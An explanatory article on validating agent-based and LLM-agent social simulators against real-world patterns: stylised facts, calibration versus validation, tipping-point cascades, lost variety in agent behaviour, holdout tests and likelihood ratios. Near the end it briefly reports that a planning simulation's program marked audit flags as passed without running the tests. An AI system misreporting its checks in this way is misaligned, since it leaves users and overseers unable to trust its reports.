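# System-level evaluation of agent-based simulators: testing whether they reproduce known real-world patterns

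## Simulators, their stages and the patterns they should reproduce

An agent-based simulation is a computer program that imitates a system, such as a market, a city or an online forum, by simulating its individual members, called agents, and how they affect each other. The overall outcome results from what the agents do and is not written into the program. Researchers run these simulations to learn how the real system might behave under conditions they cannot easily set up.

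System-level evaluation means running an agent-based simulator from start to finish and comparing its output with patterns already measured in the real system. For example, a simulated stock market should have days with very large price changes about as often as real markets do. A simulator can fail this comparison even if each of its agents, examined individually, behaves much like a person.

### From fixed rules to language models

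In *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation*, Gao, Lan and colleagues (2023) divide an agent-based simulation into agents, an environment and interactions. Each agent has its own attributes and a way of making decisions. The environment is the space the agents act in and outside conditions such as weather or policy changes. Agents interact directly, or indirectly by changing the environment others face.

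Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation is the usual first example. Households of two groups occupy squares on a grid, and a household moves to an empty square if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours belong to its own group. Households take turns following this rule until nobody moves, and the grid typically ends up sorted into blocks much more separate than the rule requires. Segregation here is a system-level pattern because it is a property of the whole grid rather than of any one household. The dissimilarity index measures it as the share of one group that would have to change district for every district to have the same mix, so 0 is perfect mixing and 1 is complete separation. *Eco3S* (2026) describes an automatic pipeline that built a version of Schelling's model from a written prompt. In that version, the index rose from 0.29 to 0.74.

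Anyone can understand a rule like Schelling's, which is its great strength, but many social scientists found such agents unconvincing as models of people. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews the complaints that the agents followed if-then statements with little room for memory, beliefs or storytelling, and that modellers often chose the rules because they seemed sensible, without data to support them.

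Large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots, offered a way around the first complaint. Instead of writing a rule, the programmer gives the model a description of a person and their situation, asks what the person does next, and feeds the answer back into the simulation. *From Individual to Society* (Mou, Ding and colleagues, 2024) lists four usual components of these LLM agents: a profile of who the agent is, a memory of what has happened to it, a planning step and a set of possible actions. The best-known early example, from 2023, put 25 such agents in a small virtual town. By 2025, a system called AgentSociety was running more than 10,000, according to the review *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap* (Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues, 2025).

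Most users of these simulators have a "what if" question, perhaps about a tax, an epidemic measure or the design of a platform. *The Collective Turing Test* (Bouleimen, De Marzo and colleagues, 2025) mentions trying out recommendation algorithms and estimating the effects of content policies. Since a recommendation algorithm is often a machine-learning system, a simulated public can also be used to test AI systems before real users meet them. In *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations*, Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues (2025) expect platforms to mix human and artificial users, and wanted to know what the artificial ones produce when left alone.

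How good a simulator has to be depends on its use. Taillandier and colleagues see value in games and participatory exercises, where a plausible story is enough. They accept exploratory work if the results hold under tests that include rewording the prompts and changing the language model. They find no methodological support at present for using unconstrained language models to make precise numerical forecasts, such as the exact effect of a policy.

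### A simulated forum

Suppose the owners of a discussion site want to know whether a new way of ranking posts would reduce hostility. They build a simulated forum and run it under the old ranking and the new one. Each round has four stages: a user writes a post, the platform ranks the available posts, other users read the posts the platform shows them, and some of those readers reply or share. The replies and shares then affect the next ranking.

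Tomašević and colleagues modelled their forum on the technology section of Voat, a site similar to Reddit. Its LLM agents can post, comment, read, search and share links. The feed orders posts by the total of likes and dislikes, puts newer posts first in a tie, and drops anything older than 96 rounds. An agent that opens a thread sees at most three earlier items. No agent takes part in the ranking stage, but Li and Tao (2026), in *AI Agents Alone Are Not (Yet) Sufficient for Social Simulation*, count ranking and exposure among the mechanisms that can dominate a simulation's outcome.

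The most direct way to test the replying stage is to show people simulated and real text side by side and ask them which is human. Bouleimen and colleagues did this with Reddit conversations, using two models from 2024, Llama 3 70B and GPT-4o. Their 203 participants made 1,205 comparisons and chose correctly in 61% of them, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulated text came from Llama 3, they chose correctly in only 56% of comparisons.

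Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025), in *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, used a trained classifier instead of human readers to separate human replies from those of nine openly available models. The classifier was at least 85% accurate when the models worked from a description of the user they were imitating. The paper's overall figure, which includes various attempts to improve the models' replies, is still 70 to 80%. The two studies used different models and data, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but a program can evidently still detect a reply that fools a human reader.

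Both experiments measure per-stage realism, not how a forum behaves as a whole. Bouleimen and colleagues gave each simulated conversation the same length and structure as its real counterpart. This is sensible for judging the writing, but it means the result cannot show whether LLM agents would produce threads of the right length on their own.

Testing a simulation of a whole forum requires facts about the forum as a whole, such as how unequally people participate. In *Super-Linear Growth and Rising Inequality in Online Social Communities*, Machado, Pacheco and colleagues (2025) counted every Reddit comment of 2021, month by month. The busiest 20% of commenters wrote 84% of the comments, and about half of all commenters wrote just one in a month. They compared communities using the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that is 0 when everybody comments equally often and approaches 1 when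 one person writes nearly everything. The coefficient rises with community size, though more slowly among the very largest communities.

Total activity follows a regular curve as well. If U is the number of people who comment in a community in a month and C the number of comments, the Reddit data fit approximately

C = U + 0.33 × U^1.27

The first term counts one comment per person, since everyone counted has commented at least once. The exponent above 1 means that additional comments grow faster than the number of commenters. A community of 1,000 commenters should have about 3,100 comments a month, about three each, and one of 100,000 should have around 840,000, more than eight each. An evaluator could run the simulated forum at several sizes and check whether its comment counts follow the same curve.

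The figures depend on who counts as a user. *The 1% Rule in Four Digital Health Social Networks* reports that, on average across four health forums, the top 1% of members wrote 73.6% of the posts and the least active 90% wrote 1.7%. These figures include people who only read, whereas Machado and colleagues left out anyone who had not commented, which may partly explain why posting looks much more concentrated in the health forums than on Reddit. *Understanding the Engagement and Interaction of Superusers and Regular Users* reports that 60 to 70% of registered users in two British forums on respiratory illness never posted. Anyone comparing a simulated forum with one of these studies has to count silent agents the same way the study counted silent users.

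Sharing provides another pattern. A share cascade is the tree of people who pass something on, starting with whoever shared it first. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) traced cascades in seven online settings, including news stories and videos on Twitter, and found that the vast majority were tiny and ended within one step of the first person. Goel's popular account of the work, *This Post Won’t Go Viral*, reports that in six of the settings, between 70 and 95% of cascades consisted of only the first person, and only 1 to 4% went further than one step.

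A simulated forum could produce replies that no judge can tell from human ones and still be unlike any forum that these researchers measured, for example if each agent commented about three times a month and a typical post passed through four successive shares. Tomašević and colleagues make the general point that realistic conversation does not guarantee realistic platform-level structure.

### Stylised facts

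Economists call a statement that is broadly true but has exceptions a stylised fact. One example is that a few users write most of the comments on online forums. Nicholas Kaldor introduced the phrase in 1961, during a dispute over theories of economic growth. He argued, in a passage that the blog post *Stylized Facts in the Social Sciences* (2022) reprints, that statistics come with too many snags and qualifications to summarise accurately. He concluded that a theorist should be free to "concentrate on broad tendencies, ignoring individual detail" and look for a hypothesis that would explain those tendencies.

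Some familiar stylised facts:

- People with more education earn more over their lives, although a doctorate may cost its holder money.
- Very large price changes in financial markets are far more common than a bell curve would predict (heavy tails), and turbulent days tend to follow turbulent days (volatility clustering).
- Households spend a smaller share of their income on food as they grow richer, which is Engel's law.

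*SimCity* (2025) compares simulated economies using a checklist of macroeconomic regularities that includes Engel's law. The market regularities have been used this way for longer. *AIvilization v0* (2026) describes reproducing them as an established test in agent-based economics of whether a synthetic market is realistic.

Stylised facts suit simulators because a simulated user seldom has a real counterpart whose next comment the program should predict, so the test is whether the simulated forum reproduces the general tendency. But because stylised facts are loose, they can also be unreliable. Robert Solow, another growth theorist, said that Kaldor's list was certainly stylised, but that one might question whether it consisted of facts. *Stylized Facts in the Social Sciences* (Hirschman, 2016), the article behind the blog post, compares stylised facts to the "phenomena" that natural scientists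 try to explain, but warns that there is far less guarantee that stylised facts are stable. A pattern found on Reddit in 2021 may not hold on another site, or on Reddit ten years later.

### Verification, calibration and validation

Comparing a simulator with stylised facts belongs to validation, which simulation scientists separate from two neighbouring tasks.

Verification means checking that a program does what its designers intended, such as removing posts from the feed after 96 rounds. For fixed rules, this is ordinary software testing. In a simulator with LLM agents, however, some of the instructions are in English, and Ju, Williams and colleagues (2024) point out that it is unclear whether the agents follow them as intended. For example, an agent whose profile describes a reluctant poster may post all day even if the code has no errors.

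Calibration means adjusting the simulator's settings until chosen outputs match real data. Tomašević and colleagues took ten 30-day samples of Voat, which averaged 576 users and slightly more than one comment per post. They used these samples to set the size and growth of the simulated population and how readily agents post and reply.

Sargent, Goldsman and Yaacoub (2016), in *A Tutorial on the Operational Validation of Simulation Models*, define operational validation as determining whether a model's output behaviour is accurate enough for its intended purpose, across the range of conditions it is meant for. They say modellers should state at the outset, or very soon after, how much error is acceptable in each output. They also recommend testing under many conditions, since a model can be valid in one and invalid in another.

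A case in their tutorial shows how a program can do what its modellers intended and still be wrong. In 1974 Anderson and Sargent compared a simulation of a computer system with the machine itself and found that graphs of the two systems' behaviour differed. The modellers had programmed the job-scheduling rule given in the description they had of the machine, but the machine used a different rule, which caused the discrepancy. Checking the code against that description would not have exposed the mistake, because the two matched.

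Calibration and validation are easy to confuse because both compare simulated numbers with real ones. If modellers tune the simulated forum until it has the right number of users, that match is not evidence that the simulator is accurate. To avoid this problem, Tomašević and colleagues validated on 30 samples of Voat that were separate from the ten they used for calibration. However, they still built some patterns into the simulator. Because real participation is unequal, they gave each active agent a budget of one to ten actions per round, drawn so that most agents do little and a few do a lot. Unequal participation in the output would therefore be a weak test of the agents.

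The two tasks also depend on each other, as *Model Capacity Frontier* (2026) explains. Calibration makes sense only if the simulator's basic design is adequate, but nobody can judge the design without first choosing some settings. When simulated and real patterns disagree, either the design or the settings may be at fault. Papers also use these terms differently. *POSIM* (2026), a simulator of public opinion on social media, applies "calibration" to all three tiers of its checks and classifies the emergence of collective patterns under verification.

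### Two meanings of meta-evaluation

A company that tries out a ranking rule in a simulated forum is using the simulator to evaluate the rule. Checking the simulator against real forums is in that sense a meta-evaluation, because it evaluates something that people use to evaluate other things.

The word has a second meaning that is at least as common. Researchers in machine translation and text summarisation use it for testing whether a metric is trustworthy, typically by checking whether its scores agree with human ratings. The "meta-validation" in *LLM-Assisted Credibility Scoring for Simulation Models* (2026) is similar. A language model scores a simulation's credibility, and meta-validation checks that the assessment is internally consistent, though a consistent assessment could still be wrong about the simulator.

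Most work on whether simulators reproduce real patterns appears under other names: macro-level validation, output validation or, following Sargent, operational validation. Li and Tao call it evaluation at the collective level. However, these labels don't reliably show what a study tests. For example, *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) uses the term "operational validity" for how well a model predicts individual users' comments, which is a test of a single stage.

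## Why realistic stages can produce an unrealistic whole

Each stage of a simulated forum uses the output of the stage before it, so an error too small to notice in one decision can affect the result many times.

### Small errors near a tipping point

Sharing makes a simple example. Suppose everyone who shares a post puts it in front of 50 new people, and each of them shares it with probability p. One sharer then leads to R = 50p further sharers on average, those lead to R² more, and so on. As long as R is below 1, the average number of sharers, including the first, is

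1 + R + R² + R³ + … = 1 / (1 − R)

If real users share with probability 0.018, R is 0.90 and the average cascade has 10 people. If simulated users share with probability 0.019, R is 0.95 and the average is 20. The two populations differ in one decision out of a thousand, yet the simulated cascades are twice as large on average. The tipping point is a probability of 0.02, where R reaches 1 and only the size of the population limits the average cascade.

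A test of the sharing stage would almost certainly miss the difference. Suppose an evaluator records 1,000 sharing decisions by simulated users. The standard error of the measured rate, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.018 × 0.982 / 1,000), or about 0.42 percentage points, four times the gap of 0.1 points. If exactly 1.8% of the sampled agents share, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 1.0% to 2.6%, which covers everything from cascades of two people to cascades that reach the whole site. Even an evaluator who knew the human rate exactly would need about 70,000 decisions before the gap was twice the standard error. The difference in cascade size is much larger, 10 against 20, but sizes vary so much that the evaluator would still need several hundred cascades to be confident.

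The error can also come from parts of the simulator other than the agents. If the ranking stage shows each shared post to 53 people instead of 50, and simulated users share at exactly the human rate, the average cascade grows from 10 people to nearly 22. Testing how human the agents seem will not detect this. Li and Tao have the same concern about scheduling, the order in which agents act, which simulator builders often treat as an implementation detail.

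A small error matters less when the sharing probability is far from the tipping point. Probabilities of 0.002 and 0.003 are also 0.1 percentage points apart, but they give average cascades of 1.11 and 1.18 people, a difference few people would care about.

In real networks, some users have many contacts and others few. Baumann and Starnini (2026), in *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents*, derive the same series for such networks. Their R is the number of further connections along which a post spreads for each additional connection that carries it. A small error in the agents' behaviour is again multiplied by 1 / (1 − R), which grows without limit as the network approaches its tipping point.

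### Lost variety

Stage tests often compare averages, but some group outcomes depend on a few unusual people. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) is the classic demonstration. In its model, each member of a crowd has a threshold, which is the number of others who must already be rioting before that person joins in.

In Granovetter's example, 100 people are in a square with thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window. The person with threshold 1 sees one rioter and joins, which brings in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 are rioting. Replacing the person with threshold 1 with someone whose threshold is 2 raises the average threshold only from 49.50 to 49.51. The window still breaks, but nobody is willing to be the second rioter, so the riot ends with one person. Granovetter imagines newspapers describing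 the first crowd as radicals and the second as solid citizens with a lone troublemaker among them.

Thresholds this neat are artificial, so Granovetter also worked out the general case. If F(x) is the share of people whose threshold is x or lower, and r is the share rioting now, then the share rioting in the next round is F(r). The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. He applied this to 100 people whose thresholds follow a bell curve with an average of 25. As he increased the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the thresholds spread, the final number of rioters rose slowly to about six. Just past a standard deviation of 12.2, the number jumped to nearly 100.

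The same equation shows the effect of too little variety in a simulator's thresholds. With a standard deviation of 15, almost everyone ends up rioting, but the riot stops at about one person if the standard deviation is 10 and the average is unchanged. A simulator with exactly the right average threshold but a third too little variety would therefore predict almost no rioting.

LLM agents seem to have this fault. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4.1 each participant's answers to more than 500 questions, then had it answer new questions as that person would. Across 19 studies, the answers of these "digital twins" varied less than the humans' answers on 154 of 164 outcomes. On average, a twin's answers were closer to those the same model gave with no personal information than to those of the person it was imitating. Switching to other models,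 including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did not improve the twins overall.

*LLM Agents as Social Scientists* (2026) also reports that agents' responses vary between 20 and 300 times less than people's. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026) reviewed 21 simulation studies in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*. Nine of the studies checked variety, and most of those nine found less of it than in human populations.

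Wu and colleagues attribute this to training. A language model learns to predict likely text, which favours common responses over rare ones and produces what they call an "average persona". Their example is a game in which players guess two-thirds of the average guess. GPT-4 reproduced the most popular human guesses, around 33, 50 and 66, but gave far fewer of the others. A population of average personas may also lack rare types such as Granovetter's window-breaker.

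Not every pattern needs variety, however. Schelling's segregated grid appears even when every household follows the same rule. Another example is the bullwhip effect, in which small changes in customer demand cause growing swings in orders further up a supply chain. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026) reports that teams of LLM agents reproduced this effect even though their orders varied much less than people's. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) likewise found human-like cooperation in groups whose members were too alike. Wu and colleagues suggest that questions about typical behaviour, or about whether a stable outcome exists, need less variety than questions about tipping points or the shape of a distribution.

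### From beliefs to actions to outcomes

In the examples so far, the agents' behaviour is slightly wrong. *Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) shows that a simulation can be unrealistic as a whole even when its agents match people perfectly on whatever the test measures.

They use Coleman's boat, a scheme associated with the sociologist James Coleman for explaining how one fact about a society leads to another. Suppose a town introduces a fine for people who don't contribute to a common fund, and contributions rise. The fine changes each resident's situation and beliefs. Residents act on those beliefs and respond to each other, and their combined actions produce a new level of contributions. In a diagram, the path runs down from the society to the individual, across from belief to action, and back up to the society, roughly in the shape of a boat's hull.

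Zheng and colleagues prove two propositions about this path, each with a constructed example. One is that matching beliefs does not guarantee matching actions. In the example, people and LLM agents have the same probability of believing that cooperation pays, 1/4 in the control condition and 3/4 in the treatment condition. People cooperate only when they believe it pays, so the treatment raises their cooperation rate from 1/4 to 3/4, an effect of 1/2. The LLM agents cooperate whatever they believe, perhaps because their developers trained them to be helpful, so the treatment effect is 0. An evaluator who compared only beliefs would miss this difference.

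The other proposition is that group outcomes can differ even if every agent takes each action exactly as often as its human counterpart. Two participants, A and B, play two rounds, choosing 0 or 1 in each, and succeed if their choices match in round two. Both choose at random in round one, and A repeats its choice in round two. In the control condition, B cannot see A's choice and also repeats its own. In the treatment condition, B sees A's round-one choice before round two. A human B copies it, while an LLM agent playing B chooses the other number.

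| | People | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|
| Probability that a participant chooses 1, in any round and condition | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of a match when B cannot see A's choice | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Probability of a match when B sees A's choice | 1 | 0 |
| Effect of letting B see | +1/2 | −1/2 |

A's choice is random, so B chooses 1 half the time whether B copies A or does the opposite. A tally of individual choices therefore looks the same for people and LLM agents, even though the treatment has opposite effects on them.

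In a simulation with many steps, a mismatch at one step can distort the next. Zheng and colleagues call this a bias cascade. Their experiments fit this account, since simulated effects agreed with human ones less often when more steps separated the treatment from the outcome.

### Testing decisions in context

Only a fairly weak stage test would miss the problem in the coordination example. An evaluator who recorded both what B saw and what B chose would notice that people copy and LLM agents do the opposite. So a defender of stage tests could reply that evaluators should test each decision in its full context.

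Baumann and Starnini's experiments support this reply. They placed 1,000 LLM agents on simulated social networks, told each agent how many of the accounts it followed had shared a political post, and asked it whether to share the post too. Separately, they measured a single agent's response by asking it the same question 200 times for each combination of the number of accounts it followed and the number of those that had shared the post.

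An agent's chance of sharing depended on more than the fraction of its contacts who had shared. With 2 sharers among 10 contacts, an agent shared at most 1% of the time. With 20 among 100, it shared between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the post. When Baumann and Starnini averaged the responses over agents with different numbers of contacts, their predictions of the final share of the population that spread the post were off by 17 to 38 percentage points on average on networks with a few very well-connected users. Predictions from the full set of responses matched the simulated cascades well, including the point at which they tipped, although one post and to a lesser extent another spread slightly earlier than predicted.

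A stage test can therefore be enough if it covers everything the agents respond to. That was unusually easy here because the agents had no memory, answered only yes or no, and saw only the post and two numbers. Even so, covering every combination of the two numbers takes around two million queries per post. Agents in a more realistic forum also have profiles, past conversations and a feed of competing posts, which create too many combinations for any evaluator to try.

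The evaluator would also need to know how people respond in each of those contexts. Baumann and Starnini didn't need human data because they used LLM agents to predict populations of LLM agents. They point out that researchers can rarely measure people's responses to their social surroundings directly, except in small controlled experiments. Testing every decision in context is therefore mostly a theoretical option for a simulator of people.

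### When errors cancel and when they grow

Another reply is that individual errors often don't matter. Economists have long argued about this, because their models assume people are rational and real people are not very rational. *Individual Irrationality and Aggregate Outcomes* (Fehr and Tyran, 2005) reviews the arguments. The most striking evidence that individual errors often don't matter is a 1993 experiment by Gode and Sunder, who filled an auction with computerised traders that made random bids and offers, restricted only by a rule against trading at a loss. Under some conditions the auction still reached the outcome that theory predicts for rational traders, so the market's rules made up for the traders' lack of intelligence.

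Averaging can also reduce errors. If six people forecast a price and each is typically off by 1, independently of the others, their average is typically off by only about 0.4. With 600 people, it is off by about 0.04. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that everybody shares, and Fehr and Tyran note that many known human biases are systematic. Averaging works particularly badly for LLM agents, because a whole simulated population often runs on one model. Peng and colleagues' digital twins tend to drift back towards the model's default answers, which suggests that many of their errors are shared.

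Whether a shared error spreads or shrinks depends on how people react to each other. Fehr and Tyran distinguish strategic complements, where one person's action gives others a reason to do the same, from strategic substitutes, where it gives them a reason to do the opposite. If you buy a share by mistake and that makes me want to buy it too, our actions are complements and the mistake spreads. With substitutes, your buying makes me want to sell, which partly undoes your mistake.

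Two laboratory markets show how large the difference can be. del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, recreated them with LLM agents from an earlier experiment with people. Six participants forecast the next price, and their average forecast helps to determine it. In a speculative market, such as one for shares or houses, expecting a high price pushes the price up. Leaving out a small random term, the rule is

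price = 20/21 × (average forecast + 3)

In a crop market, farmers who expect a high price plant more, which pushes the price down:

price = 20/21 × (123 − average forecast)

In both markets, the price stays at 60 if everyone forecasts 60. Suppose instead that all six participants forecast the last price plus 1, a shared upward bias of 1. The two equations then give a settled price of 80 in the speculative market, which is 20 too high, and about 59.5 in the crop market, which is only half a point too low. In the speculative market, each round passes on 20/21 of the previous error in the same direction, so the errors add up as the shares in a cascade do. In the crop market, the passed-on error changes sign every round, so most of it cancels.

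LLM agents reproduced the broad contrast between the two markets, with prices approaching 60 quickly in the crop market and slowly in the speculative one. However, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that the agents' forecasting strategies varied less than people's.

Fehr and Tyran saw small individual errors grow in the same way in an experiment with people. Groups of four acted as firms setting prices, and each firm did better by charging more when the others did. Halfway through, the experimenters cut the money supply by two-thirds, so every firm should have cut its prices by two-thirds too. Groups shown their profits adjusted for the price level did this fairly quickly, while groups shown plain sums of money adjusted very slowly. This happened even though the design kept any individual confusion between money and its buying power small.

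Randomness in individual decisions can also make a crowd more predictable. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) reran Granovetter's model with people who usually follow their thresholds but sometimes act against them, with an average error rate of about 3%. They drew crowds of 100 from the bell curve at its critical point, with an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 12.2. When everybody followed their threshold exactly, a quarter of the crowds rioted almost to the last person and the rest fizzled out. With occasional errors, all of them rioted within 25 rounds, because someone eventually joined before their threshold was reached and filled the gap that had stopped the riot.

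This protection has limits. Macy and Evtushenko found that groups of ten remained hard to predict, and that in crowds with far too few instigators the same randomness made outcomes less predictable. A simulator can also get this randomness wrong. If real people sometimes act spontaneously and simulated people never do, the simulated crowd may stay calm when the real one would riot.

In general, errors should shrink when they are independent and there are many agents, or when agents have reasons to offset each other's mistakes. They should grow when agents share them and have reasons to follow each other, especially near a tipping point. When a single model simulates the users of a social platform, the simulated users are likely to share errors and have reasons to follow each other, so the errors should grow.

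### How often simulators fail this way

The theoretical counterexamples prove that a simulator can pass ordinary stage tests and still get the whole wrong, but they don't show how often this happens. Granovetter and Zheng et al. built their examples to fail, whereas a real simulator might be far from any tipping point or have errors that mostly cancel.

The cascade example shows why the frequency is an empirical question. In most of the settings Goel and colleagues studied, 70% to 95% of cascades involved only one person. In the simple model with 50 readers per share, that corresponds to an R between about 0.05 and 0.36, well below the tipping point of 1. An error of 0.1 percentage points in the sharing rate would then change the average cascade by less than a tenth, so it is unlikely to double the size of an ordinary post's cascade. But real posts differ from each other much more than this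 model allows, and the few that spread widely may be much closer to the tipping point.

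## Designing the check and choosing the reference patterns

Comparing a whole simulator with the real system involves many choices, such as which patterns to use and how closely the simulator must match them. Researchers who make these choices after seeing the output can usually find some comparison that the simulator passes, so it is better to make most of them in advance.

### The check step by step

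Designing the check starts with the simulator's purpose, because every other choice depends on it. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of claim: that something might happen, why it happens, and what a policy would do. They want the strictest checks for policy claims, because readers may take simulated effects for reliable predictions. The forum's owners are making a policy claim about hostility. They also have to decide whether they need the size of the effect or only its direction. A simulator that gets the size wrong by half may still be good enough for choosing between two rankings.

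The owners then list candidate patterns from their own records and from published research, noting the people, place and period each one covers. The best candidates are close to the question the owners want the simulator to answer. Suppose the site changed its ranking once before, two years ago, and the share of hostile replies fell from 12% to 9%. Reproducing this fall is very similar to the task the owners have for the simulator. In *Validating Generative Agent-Based Models*, Sen, Ahnert and colleagues (2025) work through a similar example, a new moderation rule on Reddit's forum for vegans, and point out that hostility needs a measure. They suggest an automated toxicity scorer called Perspective API, but warn that it has validity problems too.

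It helps to write each pattern precisely enough for a computer to check. In *A Quantitative Metric to Evaluate the Satisfaction of Stylized Facts*, Martin, Wilsdorf and Uhrmacher (2025) extend a formal language for this so that a program can score how well a simulation's output satisfies each pattern. They intend the scores for calibration as well as validation.

Because matching a pattern used for calibration is not evidence, the owners next divide the patterns into some for calibration and others held out for testing. Sen and colleagues recommend fitting the simulator to an earlier period and testing it on a later one, ideally one in which the real system changed in a way the modellers can reproduce in the simulator. In the forum example, the owners would calibrate only on records from before the old ranking change.

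Holdout cases add little evidence, however, if they closely resemble the training cases. In *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026), a central planner beat two kinds of market in a simulated economy, in all ten training worlds and all five holdout worlds. The holdout worlds mostly came from the same families as the training worlds, so the holdout result added little to the training result.

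Before running anything, the owners also fix a statistic and a tolerance for each held-out pattern. The tolerance should reflect both the purpose and how much the real figure varies from month to month. Their plan might look like this, with invented figures except that the comment counts follow the Reddit curve:

| Pattern in the site's records | Role | Simulated result that passes |
|---|---|---|
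| A section with 1,000 commenters gets 3,100 comments a month | Calibration | No test |
| 12% of replies are hostile | Calibration | No test |
| A section with 10,000 commenters gets 50,000 comments a month | Held out | 40,000 to 60,000 |
| 30% of replies to hostile comments are hostile | Held out | 25% to 35% |
| The old ranking change cut hostile replies from 12% to 9% | Held out | A fall of 1.5 to 4.5 points |

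*Local Predictability and Collective Fidelity in LLM-Agent Societies* (Itkin, 2026) gives a good reason to fix comparisons early. Itkin built small statistical models to forecast how opinions change in groups of LLM agents. In early tests, information about past opinions had opposite effects on the forecasts for two language models. Itkin then fixed the predictors and the main comparisons and collected responses to 24 new statements. The contrast did not reappear in forecasts that started from the agents' initial opinions.

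Simulators make many random choices, so a single run can give an unusual result. Researchers therefore repeat the run with different seeds, the numbers that start the random-number generator. Ye and colleagues used 30 seeds per condition, and Sen and colleagues propose 100 runs for their forum. Suppose the share of hostile replies varies between runs with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points. With 10 runs under each ranking, the difference between the two averages has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so the owners could not reliably tell a fall of 3 points from no change. With 100 runs under each, the standard error falls to about 0.6 points.

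Running more seeds does not help if the result depends on how the modellers wrote the prompts. Ye and colleagues had LLM agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player gains by letting the other down but both do better if both cooperate. They described the same personality to the agents in a paragraph, a bullet list or a table. Changing only the layout shifted GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 percentage points, while the same change shifted another model's rate by only 1 point. The owners should therefore vary the wording, the language model and the order in which agents act, as well as the seed.

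They should also run some baseline simulators through the same tests. In the simplest, every user might write 3.1 comments a month, and each reply might be hostile with probability 12%, regardless of the comment it answers. This baseline matches both calibration patterns exactly. But it fails all three held-out tests, because it produces only 31,000 comments in the larger section, makes 12% of replies to hostile comments hostile, and shows no effect of the ranking change. A slightly better baseline, whose users sometimes copy the tone of the comment they answer, might pass the test on hostile replies, which would make a pass by LLM agents on that test less impressive.

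A baseline is most informative when it differs from the simulator in only one respect. *SocioVerse2* (2026) describes running Schelling's model and Sugarscape, a classic simulation of wealth inequality, once with the original rules and once with language models making the decisions. Both versions use the same observations and actions, which makes it easier to attribute any difference in results to how the agents decide. Taillandier and colleagues would accept an LLM-based explanation only if it improves on minimal rules without a language model. Simple baselines can do well. When Itkin started the forecasts for one language model after three observed rounds, a simple two-state model beat one that used information about each agent's neighbours.

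Finally, the owners report every test, including the failures and the tests that a baseline also passed. If their simulator reproduces the number of comments but not the replies to hostile comments, it may be useful for planning server capacity but not for studying hostility. Ye and colleagues also want researchers to list the design choices they varied, the results that changed and the assumptions they never checked. Readers should be somewhat suspicious of a perfect record. In the planning simulation, every audit flag was positive, but Fernández Salguero found that the program asserted several of them without running a test.

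### How much a pass is worth

A pass should raise confidence only to the extent that a bad simulator would have been less likely to pass. Call a simulator good if it is accurate enough for its purpose. If 90% of good simulators and 80% of bad ones would reproduce some pattern, then reproducing it multiplies the odds that a simulator is good by

0.90 / 0.80 = 1.125

This number, 1.125, is the likelihood ratio. An evaluator who thought the simulator had a 50% chance of being good should now think 53%. Five independent patterns of the same kind multiply the odds by 1.125^5, or about 1.8, which raises 50% to 64%. A single pattern that 90% of good simulators and only 10% of bad ones reproduce has a likelihood ratio of 9 and raises 50% to 90%. Matching that effect would take 19 of the easy patterns.

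Failing an easy test is more informative than passing it. 10% of good simulators fail the easy pattern, compared with 20% of bad ones, so a failure halves the odds that a simulator is good. One failure outweighs five passes. A paper that reports only the passes can therefore increase readers' confidence in a simulator when the full results should reduce it.

These percentages are judgements, because nobody has a large collection of simulators already known to be good or bad. Crude baseline simulators help estimate one of them, the percentage of bad simulators that reproduce a pattern. If most of the baselines reproduce it, the likelihood ratio can't be much above 1.

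### Several weak patterns at once

Strong patterns are hard to find, so ecologists have developed pattern-oriented modelling, which can work with weak ones. Volker Grimm and colleagues set out the method in 2005. It requires a model to reproduce several patterns at the same time, preferably at different scales. Many wrong models may reproduce any one of the patterns, but few will reproduce them all.

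Suppose there are 10,000 versions of the forum simulator, each with different settings or rules, and each of three patterns is reproduced by one version in ten. About 10 versions will reproduce all three patterns if the patterns are independent, compared with 1,000 if they are three descriptions of the same thing.

Patterns at different scales are more likely to be independent. The owners might look at how long individual users stay away between visits, how many different people take part in a typical thread, and how unequal participation is across the whole site. Making a few users extremely active easily produces the right inequality, but those users may then fill every thread by themselves, and the simulator will fail on the number of people per thread.

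### Indirect calibration and history-friendly models

Economists use stylised facts as filters too. Fagiolo, Moneta and Windrum (2007), in *A Critical Guide to Empirical Validation of Agent-Based Models in Economics*, describe a four-step method called indirect calibration:

1. Choose the stylised facts to explain.
2. Write rules for individual firms and workers that stay as close as possible to the evidence about real ones.
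3. Run the model with many combinations of settings and keep only those that reproduce the facts.
4. Study the surviving versions to find out what produces the facts, or to derive new regularities and look for them in real data.

One reference pattern is the Beveridge curve, the tendency for unemployment to be low when there are many job vacancies. For each combination of settings, the modellers run the model repeatedly and estimate the slope between vacancies and unemployment. They keep the combination if it could plausibly have generated the slope in the real data.

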